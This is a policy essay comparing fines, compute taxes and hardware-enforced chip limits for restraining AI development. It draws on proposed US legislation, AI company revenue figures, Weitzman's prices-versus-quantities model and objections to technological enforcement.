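Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), officials must complete several steps before a fine takes effect. The Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a serious incident has occurred, consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and order the company to act. If the company refuses, the Secretary must give notice and offer a hearing before imposing a penalty. Companies would have to build the means to shut their systems down, but, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, they would carry out the order themselves, so the bill relies on fines to make them comply.

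A mistaken fine is fairly easy to correct because the government can return the money with interest, but a developer that cancelled a lawful project for fear of a fine gets nothing back. A chip limit triggered by mistake stops the work itself. If chips rent for $2 an hour, wrongly stopping 100,000 of them wastes $4.8 million a day, and the damage is much worse if a hospital was using them. Mistakes can also let a dangerous project through. A later fine can take away the developer's profit but cannot recover a model that others have already copied, whereas a working chip limit would have stopped the training run.

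Fines have little effect on anyone who cannot pay them. A developer could put a risky project in a subsidiary that rents its chips and owns almost nothing. The kill-switch bill counts the combined revenue of related companies when determining coverage, but it does not make a parent company pay its subsidiary's fine. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began in a test with an unreleased model.

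Evading a chip limit takes smuggling or engineering, which is harder than filing a false tax return. But a technique that defeats one chip may defeat every chip of the same design, while a false return helps only the company that filed it. Tax officials can also reopen old returns and collect the unpaid tax.

Repeal is simplest for a tax, since companies owe nothing on what they do afterwards. Fines are slightly more durable, because a general federal statute preserves penalties already incurred unless the repealing law expressly cancels them. If repealing a chip limit closed the licensing office and left nobody with authority to sign new licences, all the chips would stop working as their existing licences ran out. If officials instead sent out a final update that removed the licence check, the limit would disappear at once. A later government could revive a tax by passing the old text again,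 but to revive the chip limit it would have to reinstall the check on chips whose owners did not want it. A law that creates such a limit should therefore specify who must remove the check on repeal, and how.

### Penalties set against revenue

OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of $40 billion a year, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports Anthropic's revenue as $17 billion, based on the company's stock-market filing. Over the quarter's 92 days, that is about $109 million a day for OpenAI and $185 million for Anthropic, although the two companies calculate revenue differently.

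| Daily penalty | Share of Anthropic's daily revenue | Share of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, the minimum in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| $2 million, the ordinary maximum in the kill-switch bill | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| $20 million, that bill's maximum for defying an order | 11% | 18% |

OpenAI's shares would now be slightly lower, since EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) implies revenue of about $137 million a day.

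The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with steady revenue of $40 billion, the maximum is $1.2 billion, or 11 days' revenue. But AI companies' revenue has not been steady. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times its revenue for the same months of 2025, which implies a 2025 figure near $2.6 billion for those months. If its revenue for the whole of 2025 was $5 billion, the largest EU fine in 2026 would be $150 million, less than one day's revenue at its recent pace. Basing the maximum fine on current turnover would solve this problem.

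Revenue shows whether a company can afford a fine, but whether the fine deters it depends on what it gains from the violation and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose the government orders Anthropic to shut down a model that brings in half its revenue, or about $92 million a day. If running the model costs two thirds of that, the company would lose $31 million a day in profit by obeying. Defying the order would cost at most $20 million a day, even if the fine were certain.

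These fines are also small compared with what both companies already spend. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives operating losses for the quarter of $10.9 billion at OpenAI and $567 million at Anthropic. A fine of $2 million a day for the whole quarter would come to $184 million, adding less than 2 per cent to OpenAI's loss but about a third to Anthropic's. ABC News reports that Anthropic is due to spend $70 billion on computing over the next 12 months, or about $190 million a day. A fine of $2 million a day would add about 1 per cent to that.

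A small fine may even encourage violations. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that after Israeli day-care centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, the number of late parents roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt that they were paying for the extra time. The number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Companies may respond differently from parents, but an AI company could similarly treat a daily penalty as the price of continuing to violate a restriction.

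The same fines could ruin smaller developers. A company with $100 million in yearly revenue takes in about $274,000 a day, so the $1 million minimum would be nearly four times its daily revenue. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets no maximum, so a judge could fine a large company far more, subject to the Constitution's ban on excessive fines. A drafter could also make the fine grow automatically. If it started at $1 million and doubled every day, it would exceed OpenAI's third-quarter daily revenue on the eighth day and Anthropic's on the ninth.

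Besides imposing daily fines, the kill-switch bill lets the Secretary ask the Attorney General to sue, and a judge could then order the company to obey. Executives who defied the order would risk jail for contempt of court. For the largest developers, the threat of jail would probably be a stronger deterrent than any of the fines.

### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

A government can tax an activity and let companies decide how much of it to do, or cap the amount and let the cost of complying vary. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked which is better when the government does not know what compliance will cost.

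Applied to AI, the quantity in his model is restraint, meaning the computation that developers give up. The benefit of restraint is less danger, and its cost is the value of the models that developers do not train. The government sets the tax or the cap at the level that looks best beforehand, and then the actual cost turns out higher or lower than expected. Weitzman's result is

advantage of a tax over a cap = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

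B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, or how quickly the value of one more unit of restraint changes as restraint increases. It is normally negative because the first cuts remove the most danger. C″ is the slope of marginal cost and is positive because developers give up their least valuable projects first. σ² is the variance of the cost shock, which measures how far the cost may differ from the forecast.

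If B″ = −3, C″ = 1 and σ² = 4, the advantage is 4 × (−3 + 1) / 2 = −4, so the cap is better.

A single case gives the same answer. If each unit of restraint costs developers 2 more than expected, they still hold back the planned amount under a cap. Under a tax, they hold back 2 units less, which saves 2 in unnecessary cost. But because the danger rises steeply as restraint falls, the public loses 6 in safety, for a net loss of 4. If costs are instead 2 lower than expected, developers hold back 2 units too many under the tax, and the net loss is again 4.

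If B″ were −0.5, the advantage would be +1 and the tax would be better, as it is whenever marginal benefit is flatter than marginal cost. A cap is better when marginal benefit is steeper.

The model applies well to the ordinary side effects of AI. Each extra megawatt that data centres draw strains the grid roughly as much as the one before, so the marginal benefit of reducing demand is fairly flat and a tax makes sense. The model would also apply to a danger that began at a known amount of training compute. A small excess could then be disastrous, so a cap would make more sense.

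Nobody knows where such a danger begins, however. If the point of catastrophe is equally likely to lie anywhere in a wide range, each extra unit of computation adds the same risk and B″ is zero. With the other numbers unchanged, the tax then outperforms the cap by 2, so fear of a catastrophic threshold does not by itself justify a cap in Weitzman's model.

The case for a cap is stronger when the costs and benefits of restraint rise together. As models become more capable, developers lose more by giving up a training run, but everyone else gains more from restraint. Under a fixed tax, developers would therefore hold back least when the danger was greatest. Robert Stavins analyzed this kind of correlated uncertainty in 1996. His formula subtracts the covariance of the shocks to costs and benefits, divided by C″, from the tax's advantage. If C″ is 1 and the covariance is 3, the tax's advantage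 of 2 becomes a disadvantage of 1.

The model fits badly in other ways. It adds up all restraint, so a thousand training runs of 10^24 operations count the same as one of 10^27, although the single large run may produce a far more capable AI system. Its smooth curves also describe modest changes near a chosen target, so they don't suit a change as large as human extinction.

Weitzman also assumed that companies obey whichever rule applies. For a company that can afford it, a cap enforced only by a fine of $1 million a day works like a tax of $1 million a day. Anyone who accepts the argument for a cap should therefore want enforcement that a rich company cannot pay its way out of, such as a court order, prison or a limit built into the chips.

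### Taxes on computing and AI use

Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists taxes on data-centre operators, chip importers, AI companies, their business customers or employers, without recommending any one of them. The choice of tax depends on its purpose. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that the debate jumped to "which tax?" before lawmakers had decided what they wanted to achieve.

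A compute tax is a levy on chip hours, processing power or something similar. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht argues that it is about as bad as a tax can be if the aim is to increase output and total welfare. But he agrees that it would slow automation, because taxing something produces less of it. That effect is a drawback if the goal is to raise money, but it is the purpose of the tax if the goal is to reduce AI training.

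The federal proposal closest to a self-executing rule is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar and others introduced on 6 August 2026. It would tax AI companies on the value of their tokens or on their revenue, and the money would pay for jobs in fields such as construction and child care. Fortune (2026) reports that the rate would rise automatically if unemployment climbed, and according to Thomson Reuters, it would follow the unemployment figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Skladany suggests a similar device, in which taxes on the wealthy rise as incomes become more unequal.

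If the tax is tied to the official unemployment rate, nobody has to determine whether AI caused the job losses, but an ordinary recession would also raise the tax. The trigger also depends on the independence of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose head President Trump dismissed in August 2025 after a weak jobs report.

Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'* reports Casar's argument that a token tax would raise money even if employers cut jobs before AI companies make a profit. OpenAI and Anthropic are both losing money, so a tax on their profits would now raise little. But a tax on tokens sold applies to the use of released models, so a developer could train a dangerous model and keep it for internal use without owing anything on it.

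An electricity tax would cover training as well. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed 1 cent per kilowatt-hour for data centres above 1 megawatt, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. A 20-megawatt site that spent about three weeks on a training run of 10^25 operations would use 9.7 million kilowatt-hours and owe $97,000. In 2024 the European Commission estimated that such a run cost tens of millions of euros, so the tax would add well under 1 per cent to the cost. That would not stop anyone from training a model, though the revenue might pay for public works.

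Senator Ron Wyden would end existing tax incentives for building data centres and add an excise tax on those that mainly handle AI, according to Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026). His Senate Finance Committee white paper (2026) exempts small corporate computer departments and small local operators that do not sell to the largest cloud companies. Exemptions like these spare businesses nobody meant to tax, but also give companies a reason to restructure until they qualify.

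The excise tax would take a low single-digit percentage of gross revenue. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax*, warns that this could push tax rates on data centres above 100 per cent. This can happen when margins are thin. If an operator's profit is 2 per cent of its revenue, a 3 per cent tax on revenue takes 150 per cent of that profit. The Tax Foundation, a research group that favours simple taxes, adds that ending the incentives may drive investment overseas. If a restriction merely moved computing abroad, the United States would lose both the revenue and the ability to inspect the chips.

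Senator Sanders has proposed a tax that companies would pay in shares. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) describes a 50 per cent stake in every AI company with at least $200 million in gross receipts. When a company issued more shares, the government would automatically take enough of them to keep its half. The fund holding these shares would pay the public 5 per cent of its average value each year. At the $7 trillion Sanders hopes for, that would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 per person a year. The article's headline wrongly gives this as a monthly amount.

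Such a tax would be much harder to undo than an ordinary one. Repeal would stop new tax payments, but the government would still own the shares until it sold them or gave them back, and everyone who received a cheque would have a reason to object, as Swiss residents would if they lost their refunds from the heating levy. The government's representatives on each company's board could also vote for a pause. But like Washington's cut of H200 sales, the shares would give the government a financial interest in the industry's growth, and a pause that halved the companies' value would also halve the payments to the public.

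None of these federal taxes is law, and none has a rate designed to slow AI development. Such a rate would have to be very high and keep rising. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with 2.8 times less computation each year. At that rate of improvement, a 180 per cent tax on computing would offset only one year of progress, and the tax would have to reach about 680 per cent after two years to keep the cost of a given capability from falling. A legislature could write that schedule into law, but judging by the budget rules, it would probably waive increases that large before they took effect.

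### Rules that nobody can disobey

Some legal scholars object to technical enforcement even when the rule is good. In *The Future of the Internet* (2008), Jonathan Zittrain warned that remotely controlled devices would allow nearly perfect enforcement. One of his examples was a Texas court that in 2006 ordered the television company EchoStar to disable video recorders already in customers' homes because they infringed a TiVo patent. An appeals court suspended the order. Roger Brownsword worries that when designers remove an option instead of forbidding it, which he calls technological management, people lose the chance to do right by choice. Timo Rademacher asked in the title of a 2020 paper whether people need a right to violate the law.

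Their objection is partly practical. A driver who speeds to a hospital can explain the emergency to a judge afterwards, but a car that cannot exceed the limit allows no exception. Courts also learn about bad laws from people who break them. In 1961 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Connecticut's ban on contraceptives, largely because the state hardly ever enforced it. Estelle Griswold and the physician C. Lee Buxton then opened a birth-control clinic and were arrested and fined $100 each. The Court struck down the law on their appeal in 1965. If the ban had been physically impossible to break, they could not have challenged it by appealing a conviction.

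The argument about test cases is weaker for AI chips. A company whose chips stop working has an obvious loss and can sue immediately, without breaking any law. Reform through disobedience also matters less when a rule binds a few dozen developers that can hire lawyers and lobbyists. At the lower limit of 10^24 operations in the MIRI draft treaty, the rule would also bind universities and small companies, so the objection would be stronger.

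The need for exceptions is harder to dismiss as an objection to chip limits. A developer might find that a widely used model has a dangerous fault that can only be repaired by training past the limit. If the penalty is a fine, the developer can make the repair and then argue that it was necessary. If the chips themselves enforce the limit, it first has to convince whoever holds the keys to unlock them, perhaps while the fault is causing harm.

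AI agents, as well as chips, could make enforcement nearly perfect. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to help enforce the law and thinks their abilities could both strengthen and undermine institutions based on the rule of law. An agency that used them to check every company's records might detect nearly every violation. But companies could still choose to break the rule and pay, whereas a chip would prevent the violation.

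Critics of the kill-switch bill add that officials could misuse the power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, thinks misuse is more likely than the government stopping a rogue system in time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and do no more. The article also mentions a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch, which failed partly because it would have created a single point of failure.

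Supporters of technical enforcement can reply that it can include appeals. The kill-switch bill gives a company 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the company must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. A licensing system for chips could use the same steps, although five days may be too long if the stopped chips run something essential.

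### The price of an emergency override

An emergency override would be quicker than an appeal, but it also weakens the limit. Suppose that seven of nine key-holders must sign to relax a training limit, but any three can suspend it for 72 hours in an emergency. In that time, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s would perform about 10^24 operations. Ten suspensions in a row would allow about 10^25. If the three can renew the suspension as often as they like, they can in effect repeal a limit that was supposed to require seven signatures to relax.

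The limit is therefore only as durable as its easiest exception. Congress got around pay-as-you-go in a similar way, by labelling costs as emergencies. A drafter could allow only two suspensions a year, which would hold the same 10,000 chips to about 2 × 10^24 extra operations, and lower the normal limit to compensate. But in a third emergency, the key-holders would have to find seven signatures or let the harm continue.

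An override would be safer if it were limited by number of operations instead of hours. It could let a hospital's computers keep working without allowing enough computation for a large training run. It would be better still to limit the override to running existing models, since few emergencies require a new one, but the chips would then have to distinguish running a model from training one, which is not possible with the simplest licences.
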